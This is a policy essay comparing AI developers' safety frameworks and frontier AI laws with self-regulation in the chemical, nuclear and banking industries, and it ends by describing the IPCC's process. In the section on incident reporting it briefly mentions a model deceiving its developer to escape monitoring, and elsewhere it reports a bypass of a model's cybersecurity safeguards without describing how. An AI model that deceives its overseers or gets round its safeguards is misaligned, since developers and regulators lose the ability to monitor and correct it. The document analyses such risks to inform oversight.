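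### Competitor clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's two closest rivals had already made their safeguards depend on what other developers did. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall danger. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

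Google DeepMind's clause has fewer conditions. In the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company presented some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they protect society only if all relevant developers adopt them. It warned that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted them too.

Each clause is reasonable for the company that wrote it, but together they mean that one careless developer, even one that has signed nothing, can give all three companies a reason to relax their safeguards. OpenAI's condition that its safeguards stay stronger than that developer's limits how far it can relax them, but if the developer is very careless, OpenAI could meet the condition with weak safeguards.

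Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own promises, and by June 2026 the AI Safety Index had found four companies retreating from unilateral pauses. Anthropic cannot be the only cause of this retreat, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind had written their exit clauses about a year before version 3.0.

### Reactions to the change

Williams and Freund at first opposed the new policy but came to support it cautiously. As they see it, Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exit, which would have tempted it to play down the risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and publish more, which they think was the best choice. They particularly value the reports on in-house models, which no other frontier company was producing in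 a structured way.

They also accept that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a public promise would have attracted scrutiny and perhaps regulators, while admitting to high risk in a Risk Report and releasing the model anyway will cause the company much less trouble. They also list promises Anthropic could easily have made on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases its most capable models. This list weakens their defence of the change. Honesty is a good reason to withdraw a promise one does not expect to keep, but it does not explain why Anthropic put so little in its place.

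Much harsher criticism came on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories call Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuse it of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning about the danger, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center specifically named the dropped pause commitment. The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI development to go faster. The statement had more than 1,000 signatories within a week, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

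Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, but it is only partly fair to say it did so quietly, since it published the new text with a long explanation. That explanation never used the word "pause", although Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, called the move away from pausing the revision's biggest change.

Amodei addressed the same criticisms in his essay of 30 November. He admitted many mistakes but argued that Anthropic's record supports its strategy of leading the field and drawing other companies towards safer practices. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed starting to train its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, and would wait longer if progress was too slow. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" when US rivals are rarely more than a few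 months apart. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that day, which is weak evidence that a short pause costs less than companies fear.

Amodei's proposals for all AI companies go well beyond what Anthropic will do alone. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days before it uses a much more powerful model to help build the next one. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Amodei suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for every company.

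## How self-regulation fared in chemicals, nuclear power and banking

Companies in other industries promised to police themselves before AI developers did. US electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, chemical makers launched the Responsible Care programme in the 1980s, and banks formed the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in 2021. Researchers have studied the results of all three, and only INPO seems to have worked.

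| | Chemicals | Nuclear power | Banking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the rules | The trade association wrote codes, and each company chose its own targets | INPO, whose board consists mainly of utility chief executives | The alliance wrote guidelines, and each bank chose its own targets |
| Who checked | The companies themselves, until outside certification became compulsory in 2005 | INPO's staff and engineers from other utilities | Mostly the banks themselves |
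| What happened to violators | The association had expelled nobody by 2000 | Low ratings, dearer insurance and, at worst, a shutdown | Very little, and any bank could leave |
| Measured result | No cut in pollution that researchers could credit to the programme | Much safer plants, for several reasons | No detectable change in lending |

### Chemical plants after Bhopal

In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The whole chemical industry's reputation suffered. The share of Americans who viewed the industry favourably fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. Canadian firms launched Responsible Care in 1985, and in 1989 the main US trade association made it a condition of membership.

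The US programme had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but none limited how much a company could pollute. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that a firm could meet the requirement to reduce waste by using less office paper. Each company graded its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but never had, partly because antitrust law often limits the penalties that competitors may agree to impose on one another.

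King and Lenox tested whether the chemical industry's self-regulation programme could work without penalties. Using the toxic emissions that 3,606 US chemical plants reported to the government from 1987 to 1996, weighted by each chemical's toxicity, they compared members of the programme with the rest of the industry. Before 1990 the two groups were cutting emissions at about the same rate. After that, non-members' yearly cuts grew by about 11 percentage points and members' by only about 2. The companies that joined also polluted more than others of their size and type, perhaps because they had the most to gain from the programme's reputation.

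This gap remained when King and Lenox compared each firm only with its own past. Members also improved more slowly on the study's other measure, which compares a plant with others of its size in its sector, but that difference was no longer statistically significant under the same test. King and Lenox are therefore more confident that Responsible Care did not help than that it did harm. It may have helped indirectly, by drawing public attention to the companies that had stayed out.

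A harder problem is that companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members in ways that also affected their pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed this using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They looked for influences on a firm's decision to join that should not affect pollution at the plant they were studying. Their working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Political pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might persuade the company to join, which would also bring its Louisiana plant into the programme. But that pressure would not by itself make the Louisiana plant cleaner.

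Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing nearly four years of average progress. The exact figure should be treated with some caution, because the working paper had found smaller increases, and only in some versions of the analysis. In the working paper's raw figures, members' toxic air pollution per employee fell faster than non-members', so the result depends on how well the statistics account for differences between the two groups. But neither research team found that the programme reduced pollution.

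Responsible Care seems to have done better on accidents, which became less likely at members' plants in the same period, possibly because an explosion destroys the company's own property, while most of the harm from emissions falls on other people. If so, members followed the codes where it served their own interests.

King and Lenox had hoped that outside verification would fix the programme. According to the Duke Chronicle (2002), the industry told critics that year that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with third-party checks. From 2005 every member had to obtain outside certification. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. Li, Khanna and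 Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on accidents.

These results suggest that adding auditors is not enough to make self-regulation work, probably because an auditor can certify that a company has a proper management system without requiring it to pollute less.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

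In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission called for strict government standards and told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". The utilities founded INPO two months later. Detroit Edison's chief executive, Walter McCarthy, told the other utilities' chief executives that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the first in-depth history of INPO, takes its title from this remark. The utilities depended on one another because, as Taylor and Wolak (2012) explain in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, electricity can come from other sources, so a government could close every reactor in the country after one bad accident.

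The most detailed account of INPO's inspections comes from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which studied INPO in 2010 as a possible model for the oil industry. INPO visited each of the 66 US nuclear sites every two years with a team of about 20. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and a third were engineers from other utilities who joined for that inspection only. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site and up to two more on the report. INPO matches industry salaries, so it can hire people who know as much as those they inspect, which government agencies often struggle to do.

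INPO graded each site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president gathered the chief executives in a private room and showed them everyone's grades. Anyone with a 4 had to explain it on the spot. One chief executive told Rees that this was "management by embarrassment", and that nobody in the room wanted his peers to see him as a poor performer. About 40% of sites had a 1. A 5 leads to a shutdown, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

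The public never saw the grades. INPO at first sent its reports to the whole industry, but Rees noticed that they were worded very diplomatically because the chief executives worried about what frank reports might do to them. INPO then began to give each report only to the plant's owner. James Ellis, who later headed INPO, said this made discussions more candid.

INPO's ratings also affected what utilities paid for insurance, because the mutual company that insures reactor owners against damage to their plants could look at the ratings and charged well-run sites less. No utility ever tried to leave INPO. One that did would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight elsewhere, and would probably have lost its cover.

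INPO cannot close a plant, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, can. INPO meets the NRC four times a year and reports serious problems at particular plants. The regulator's backing mattered most at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors found pervasive safety problems there, including staff asleep on the job. Repeated inspections and a stern letter to the chief executive did not fix them. The NRC then ordered a shutdown, and an industry panel convened by INPO condemned the owner's plan for restarting the plant. In 1988 several top executives lost their jobs. Peer pressure alone had failed for more than two years before the NRC stepped in, though INPO's defenders cite the case as proof of its power.

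Safety at US nuclear plants has improved a great deal since INPO was founded. The plants have had no major accident since Three Mile Island and far fewer emergency shutdowns. The risk of an unplanned outage fell most at the plants where it had been highest, as one would expect if INPO was pressing the worst performers to improve. But Taylor and Wolak name several other causes, including changes at the NRC, mergers that put more plants under experienced operators, and pricing rules that rewarded reliable operation. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also note that almost all firms in a concentrated industry tend to join such a programme at once, which leaves few outsiders for comparison. The statistical evidence that INPO worked is therefore weaker than the evidence that Responsible Care did not.

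INPO's critics mostly worry about its effect on the regulator. Understanding Society's *Organizational factors and nuclear power plant safety* (2022) says the industry resisted inspections of its management in the 1980s and the NRC deferred to INPO instead. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), from a group that investigates government failures, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". The Union of Concerned Scientists has questioned whether an industry-funded body can be impartial. INPO also did not prevent a near-disaster at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Managers there had repeatedly put off cleaning and inspections to save money and restart the reactor sooner (Lochbaum 2017), and a breach could have caused an accident worse than Three Mile Island.

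### The rise and end of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance began in April 2021 with the backing of the UN Environment Programme. Its members promised to bring the emissions they finance to net zero by 2050, and at its peak it had nearly 150 members, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025).

Even at its height the alliance seems to have had little effect on what banks did. Sastry, Verner and Marques Ibanez (2024), in *Business as Usual*, used confidential European records of individual loans to compare banks that had made net-zero commitments with banks that had not. The committed banks had cut lending to the sectors they were targeting, such as oil and gas, by 20% since 2018, but the other banks had cut theirs by just as much, The Japan Times (2024) reported. The committed banks did not finance more renewable energy either,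 and their borrowers were no more likely to set climate targets or reduce emissions. The data were good enough to rule out even a moderate effect. As in chemicals, many of those that signed up had the most to answer for. An earlier version of the paper, published by the European Central Bank, found that the largest banks and those most exposed to polluting industries were more likely to join.

The alliance then collapsed quickly. Six of the largest US banks, including JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and Citigroup, left between late December 2024 and early January 2025, just before President Trump's inauguration. Canada's six largest followed within weeks. In April the alliance dropped its strict requirement that targets aim to limit warming to 1.5°C, but HSBC, Barclays and UBS still left in the summer, according to ESG Dive (2025). On 3 October the remaining members voted to close it. Its guidelines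 remain available for any bank to use.

Insurance Journal (2025) reported that some US lawmakers had alleged that membership broke antitrust law. Banks began leaving the alliance after the election of a president who favoured more oil and gas. In its own explanation in August, the Net-Zero Banking Alliance (2025) said that it was "responding to member input" and that a set of guidelines was now the best way to support banks around the world.

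Politics explains the speed of the alliance's collapse better than it explains the failure to change lending, which Sastry and colleagues had measured before any of the large US banks left. But the collapse shows how little kept banks in the alliance. Members lost almost nothing by leaving, and staying had begun to expose the US banks to legal and political risk.

### Which of INPO's advantages frontier AI has

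Andrew King, who studied Responsible Care with Lenox, argues in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that successful programmes have an outside force to discipline members, impartial checks on compliance, and a forum for revising the rules. INPO had all three, and its members also worried about one another's safety records. Frontier AI has some of these advantages but lacks the most important ones.

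Chemical companies shared a reputation, as nuclear utilities did, but that wasn't enough to make self-regulation work. King and Lenox suggest this is because a trade association can protect its industry's reputation by influencing public opinion without reducing pollution. Nuclear utilities had stronger reasons to care about one another. An accident at any plant could close all of them, and because the government regulated their prices, utilities had little to gain from each other's troubles.

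AI developers compete for the same customers, and so far the government has not punished all of them for one company's problem. The export control order of June 2026 applied only to Anthropic and left its rivals free to sell their models. A catastrophe might change that, as Three Mile Island did for the utilities, but an AI equivalent of INPO would then come only after terrible harm. Even then, the threat to the industry might be weaker than it was for the utilities. Taylor and Wolak observe that banks escaped the worst of the backlash after the 2008 financial crisis because the economy cannot do without them, and governments may come to see AI in the same way.

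The small number of frontier developers should make mutual inspection easier, and an industry-funded body could afford to hire people who understand the models. But nuclear plants use a few well-known designs, and their operators have little to hide from one another. When the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill considered a body like the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations for oil drilling, a senior regulator warned that companies might not want competitors to see their technology. This objection is surely stronger in AI, where a visiting engineer from a rival could learn how to build a better model.

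AI companies would therefore probably need inspectors who work for none of them, such as METR or a government institute. They would need to visit much more often than every two years, since developers can release several models in that time. They should also test the models and try to break the safeguards themselves, because an auditor who only confirms that a company has a safety framework and follows its procedures may change as little as the chemical industry's certifiers did under Responsible Care.

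Neither the Frontier Model Forum nor the planned standards authority has any known power to fine a developer or stop a release. Insurance would be the most attractive part of INPO to copy, because it rewards safety without anyone having to order it. It worked in nuclear power partly because the owners were insuring their own expensive plants, but most of the damage from an AI catastrophe would fall on people other than the developers.

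Antitrust law could also hinder self-regulation in AI, as it did in chemicals. If AI companies agreed among themselves to delay their releases, they could face the same accusation as the banks. Oil executives also wanted assurances that joint safety work would not lead to antitrust claims, so a serious industry body for AI may need explicit legal protection.

The Deepwater Horizon commission concluded that self-policing can supplement government oversight but cannot replace it. Between 2004 and 2009, offshore oil and gas workers died at more than four times the rate in US waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. The commission attributed the difference to safety cultures and regulation. US regulators had relied heavily on standards from the American Petroleum Institute, also the industry's main lobbyist, and industry officials admitted that the standards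 had become a "lowest common denominator" that almost any company could meet. In finance, the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks from 2004 under a voluntary programme, which its chairman ended in 2008 as "fundamentally flawed".

The June order shows that the US government can force a frontier model offline, but a one-off order is very different from a permanent agency that understands the technology and can take reports from an industry inspector. Without such an agency, copying INPO's confidentiality would be a mistake, because a damning report on an AI company might never reach anyone who could act on it.

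The NRC also had authority over every plant that INPO inspected, whereas frontier developers work in several countries. An American institute with good inspectors and the backing of a strong regulator would still have no power over a developer in China.

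## Laws that turn company safety policies into duties

Anthropic and its rivals invented safety frameworks as voluntary documents, and governments have since made large parts of them compulsory. The California and New York legislatures both wrote into their statutes that the major developers had already made such frameworks standard practice, but that not all of those developers disclosed enough to protect the public.

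Both states first considered stricter laws. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and asked a group of experts for a report, which became the basis of SB 53 a year later. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called SB 53 much narrower than the vetoed bill and "very light-touch". In New York, the legislature originally passed a ban on releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final text, without that ban, in March 2026. These laws therefore require little of a company that already has a good framework, and more of a large rival that has never published one.

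The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. A code of practice from July 2025 details how they can do this. Georgetown University's research centre CSET explains that the code is voluntary but the Act is binding. The European Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed the code.

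### The four laws compared

The three state laws share their main definitions, as AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) show. They define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The heaviest duties, including the framework requirement, apply only to "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

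| Law | Who is covered | What must be published | Incident deadline | Outside audit | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models on the EU market | Summaries of the framework and model report, where needed to reduce risk; the report itself goes to the EU's AI Office | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | No yearly audit, but the AI Office can demand access to a model | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
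| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, mainly large ones | Framework, and a report with each new model | 15 days | No | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers, mainly large ones | Framework, and a report with each new model | 72 hours | No | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers, mainly large ones | Framework, a report with each new model, and a redacted audit report | 72 hours | Yearly, from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |

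The EU deadlines come from BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* and the fines from Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until 2027 to comply, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU*.

The penalties differ far more than the duties. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue could face a fine of up to $1.5 billion in the EU, but at most $3 million for a repeated violation in New York or Illinois. A state fine would have little financial effect on such a company, although it might care about the lawsuit and the publicity.

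The state laws' short deadlines also apply only to a narrow set of events. A "critical safety incident" generally must involve death or injury, or damage of more than $1 billion. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

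Perhaps more usefully, all three states require large developers to send officials a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use in-house. Officials keep these summaries confidential, but at least someone outside the company receives them.

The state laws' threshold of 10²⁶ operations could exclude models as capable as those it now covers if developers learn to train them with less computing power. California's legislature partly foresaw this. It noted that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks, and it told a state department to recommend every year whether to update the definitions.

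### What the company still decides

The state laws require a large developer to describe its own risk thresholds, the safeguards that follow and how it reviews them before release, and then to comply with what it has written. None of the laws defines how dangerous a model has to be before its developer must act. Failing to comply is an offence, which it would not be under a voluntary commitment. The laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

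But all three laws still allow a company to change its promises by rewriting its framework, if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. In February 2026, when California's law was already in force, Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause. The law does not require a company to make such a promise or forbid it to withdraw one.

The laws may even encourage vaguer promises, because a prosecutor can much more easily enforce a commitment to stop development at a particular test score than a commitment to "consider" stopping. Company frameworks were full of such vague wording before any of these laws took effect. New York has the best chance of correcting this because its new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules on reporting and publication, although the statute does not clearly let that office set the danger thresholds itself.

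Companies that sign the EU code also write their own frameworks, but the AI Office does not have to accept their judgement. Since 2 August 2026, the Office has been able to demand information, evaluate a model, require a company to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Of the four jurisdictions, only the EU has a frontier law that provides for taking a model off the market because of its risks.

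The AI Office may use these powers sparingly. The European Commission calls technical talks with companies its "first tool of choice" and plans to use its formal powers where talks are not enough. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the office's planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A panel of 60 independent experts will help the office, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

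### Why the Illinois audits differ

DLA Piper (2026) considers the three state laws very similar apart from Illinois's audit requirement. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that advocates had wanted audits in California and New York too, but that the requirement was dropped from both laws.

From 2028 every large developer must hire an outside auditor each year to check whether the developer has complied with the law's framework and reporting rules. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents, though the developer may insist that the auditor reads them on its premises and takes no notes. The auditor reports any material departures from the rules and assesses the developer's internal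 controls. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report, and send the redacted copy to the state.

In California and New York, officials mostly have to rely on what the company or a whistleblower tells them. Cooley (2026) therefore sees the Illinois law as a possible next phase of regulation, in which outsiders verify what companies disclose.

The audit still has two weaknesses. The company chooses and pays the auditor, and the auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework, not whether the framework's thresholds are safe. Outside certifiers did a similar job for chemical companies under Responsible Care, with no detectable effect on pollution. Illinois has an advantage because its attorney general can sue over violations, but a company with an undemanding framework could pass the audit every year. The delay until 2028 at least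 gives auditors time to build expertise.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government's most forceful action against a frontier model was an export control order, which did not rely on any of these laws. The Commerce Department's directive of 12 June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for about two weeks. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

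The government cited national security. According to Anthropic, the bypass that worried officials affected Fable 5's safeguards on certain cybersecurity tasks, such as finding flaws in software. If the bypass was serious, the government had a good case for acting within days. Congress had passed no law designed for stopping an unsafe model.

Export controls were a poor substitute. They restrict who may receive a technology, but a bypass works equally well for Americans and foreigners. The order itself would have let US citizens keep access to both models. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reported that it shut out citizens of allied countries and even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled the models for everyone only because it could not easily sort its users by nationality.

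Anthropic called the matter a misunderstanding and objected to the lack of a proper statutory process. The criticism is sound, even though Anthropic had a commercial interest in making it, because a standing procedure would have required officials to give reasons and allowed someone independent to test them. The export control directive came only ten days after President Trump signed an executive order to set up a federal framework for AI, according to Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive*.

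### The dispute over federal override

A federal law can override state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption in the US. The Trump administration has long wanted to preempt state AI laws. One executive order told the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws that conflict with federal policy and to explain how the states that passed them might lose broadband funding. The department had not done so by April 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence and Other Developments* (2026). A leaked draft order, published in *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*, had described SB 53 as "complex and burdensome" and based on a "purely speculative suspicion" of catastrophe.

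The administration had more success in court. Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement of the state's AI law the same day the Justice Department joined a case against it, and three days later the court blocked enforcement (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Colorado's lawmakers then moved to replace the law with a narrower one.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of a Great American AI Act. It would impose federal requirements on frontier developers and block states from regulating AI development for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). IAPP's *A view from DC* notes that states could apparently still regulate how people use AI. But the three frontier laws mostly regulate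 developers, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that the draft could override all of them.

Supporters of a federal override want one national rule for companies that sell to the whole country. The argument is weaker for frontier models than for AI in general, because the three state laws are so alike. All three also let a developer meet the state's incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule that is at least as strict, and Illinois also expects equivalent audits. When he signed the Illinois law, Governor JB Pritzker said that Congress "ought to be passing similar legislation", the Daily Herald reported. The disagreement is therefore over whether weaker federal laws should override state ones. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls the Obernolte–Trahan draft the best federal proposal so far on frontier safety, but thinks that its sweeping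 override would make it do more harm than good.

Anthropic's own proposal met the same objection. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This would have supplied the procedure missing in June, but set a very high bar for using it. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording on state law, which it admitted was "not precise enough".

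Democrats then won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, 2026) argues that strong AI legislation has become much more likely, though it would still need President Trump's signature. A federal override of state laws now looks harder to pass without serious federal safety rules. Unless Congress acts first, New York's law and much of Illinois's will take effect on 1 January.

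### Where national law stops

A large market's rules can influence companies well beyond its borders. CSET thought that the EU code might shape expectations of frontier developers around the world, and a company that has written a risk report for the EU can easily use it elsewhere. But New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, and the Commission can remove a model only from the European market. A foreign developer can avoid either law by staying out of the market it covers.

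The state laws also do little to get information to other countries. California and Illinois allow officials to share incident reports with the federal government and with bodies within the state, but their laws do not mention foreign governments. New York's broader wording, "other governmental entities", leaves the choice to the office. The Kenyan or Indian government may therefore never learn of an incident involving a model that its citizens use. All three states also exclude lawful activity of the US federal government from their definition of catastrophic risk, and that activity may be what other countries worry about most.

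The June order showed the opposite problem, since one government's decision cut off users in countries that had no say in it and could not see the evidence. If Europe recalled a dangerous model and the United States did not, Europeans would lose access to it, but someone abroad could still use it to launch a cyberattack against them.

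## How the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change works

The Kenyan and Indian governments receive the same assessment of the evidence on climate change as the US and German governments. All four countries belong to the IPCC and can help decide what it studies and object to the wording of its summaries. The IPCC cannot make any country cut its emissions.

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988, and the UN General Assembly endorsed it that December. IPCC authors review published research and do no original research for the panel, and its rules require reports to be relevant to policy but "neutral with respect to policy", as Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the panel's current deadlock explains. A report can therefore include estimates of the warming caused by a given amount of carbon dioxide, but it cannot recommend how much warming governments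 should accept.

### Governments, Bureau and authors

The IPCC has 195 member governments, according to the IPCC. They meet in plenary at least once a year and decide by consensus on the budget, the work programme and the outline of each report. For each assessment cycle, which lasts roughly five to seven years, they elect a Bureau of 34 scientists from all regions of the world. Members of the Bureau lead three working groups:

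- Working Group I covers the physical science of climate change.
- Working Group II covers its effects and how people can adapt to them.
- Working Group III covers mitigation, meaning ways to limit emissions.

Each group writes its own report, and a synthesis report combines the three. The IPCC does not pay the Bureau or the hundreds of authors, so their employers in effect donate their time. Governments usually pay for their own scientists' travel, and a central trust fund helps those from developing countries. This arrangement keeps the IPCC's costs low for its size but makes it depend heavily on the goodwill of universities and a few donor governments.

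Governments have the most influence at the beginning and end of a report, when they agree on its outline and approve its summary. In between, scientists choose the authors, write the chapters and decide how to respond to criticism.

### One report from outline to approval

Working Group I's contribution to the Sixth Assessment took four years and three months, including a four-month extension because of the COVID-19 pandemic. The dates and most of the figures below come from the IPCC's *Preface* to the report.

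| Stage | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | May 2017 | Experts met to draft an outline |
| Approval of the outline | September 2017 | Governments agreed on the chapters in plenary |
| Choice of authors | January 2018 | The Bureau chose authors from lists of nominees |
| First draft | 2019 | Experts sent 23,462 comments |
| Second draft | 2020 | Experts and governments sent 51,387 comments |
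| Final draft of the summary | 2021 | Governments sent 3,158 comments |
| Approval | 26 July to 6 August 2021 | Governments approved the summary line by line |

Governments can nominate authors but cannot appoint them. Observer organisations and the IPCC Bureau also make nominations, and the working group's own Bureau selects a team that represents a range of expertise, views and regions. For this report it chose 198 main authors and 36 Review Editors. According to the IPCC, these 234 people came from 64 countries, with 41% from developing countries and economies in transition. Women made up 28% of the team, and 63% had never worked on an IPCC report before. Another 615 scientists contributed material on particular points.

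IPCC authors assessed more than 14,000 publications available by 31 January 2021. Carbon Brief's *Guest post* on the citations estimated that only 11 of the cited works were in languages other than English, although about a fifth of the authors who answered a survey said their teams had assessed some non-English work. A panel that reviews published research reproduces its gaps, including the shortage of studies by scientists in poorer countries.

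Altogether, 1,891 expert reviewers and 47 governments sent 78,007 comments. Fewer than a quarter of the member governments commented. Review Editors check that the authors have properly considered every substantive comment. The IPCC publishes the comments with the authors' responses, so outsiders can see which objections the authors rejected and why.

In the last stage, governments approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line. Delegates see each sentence on a screen and propose changes, and the authors say whether each change agrees with the underlying chapters. Small groups work on the hardest disputes. A sentence passes only when no government still objects, and the authors can refuse a change that would make it scientifically wrong. Governments then accept the full report as a whole, without rewriting its chapters. The 2021 summary had about 30 pages, drawn from a report of some 2,500.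 Its approval session, the first held online, took more than 186 hours of meetings, or about six hours per page.

### What "likely" means

Hundreds of authors could easily use the same word for very different degrees of certainty, so the IPCC gives its terms fixed probabilities.

| Term | Probability that the finding is true |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
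| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | Above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

A second scale, from very low to very high confidence, describes how good the evidence is and how much experts agree. Authors may express confidence in a finding even when they cannot put a probability on it.

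The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* (2021) uses both the likelihood scale and the confidence scale for climate sensitivity, which is the long-term warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. It gives a best estimate of 3°C and, with high confidence, a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C. "Likely" means that the assessed chance of the true value being in this range is at least 66%, which leaves up to a one-in-three chance that it lies outside. The 2013 report gave a likely range of 1.5°C to 4.5°C and no best estimate. A government comparing the two reports can see how much the likely range narrowed in eight years.

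The same vocabulary also lets readers follow a conclusion from one report to the next. In 2001 the IPCC judged that humans had likely caused most of the recent warming. It raised this to very likely in 2007 and extremely likely in 2013, and in 2021 it called human influence on warming "unequivocal".

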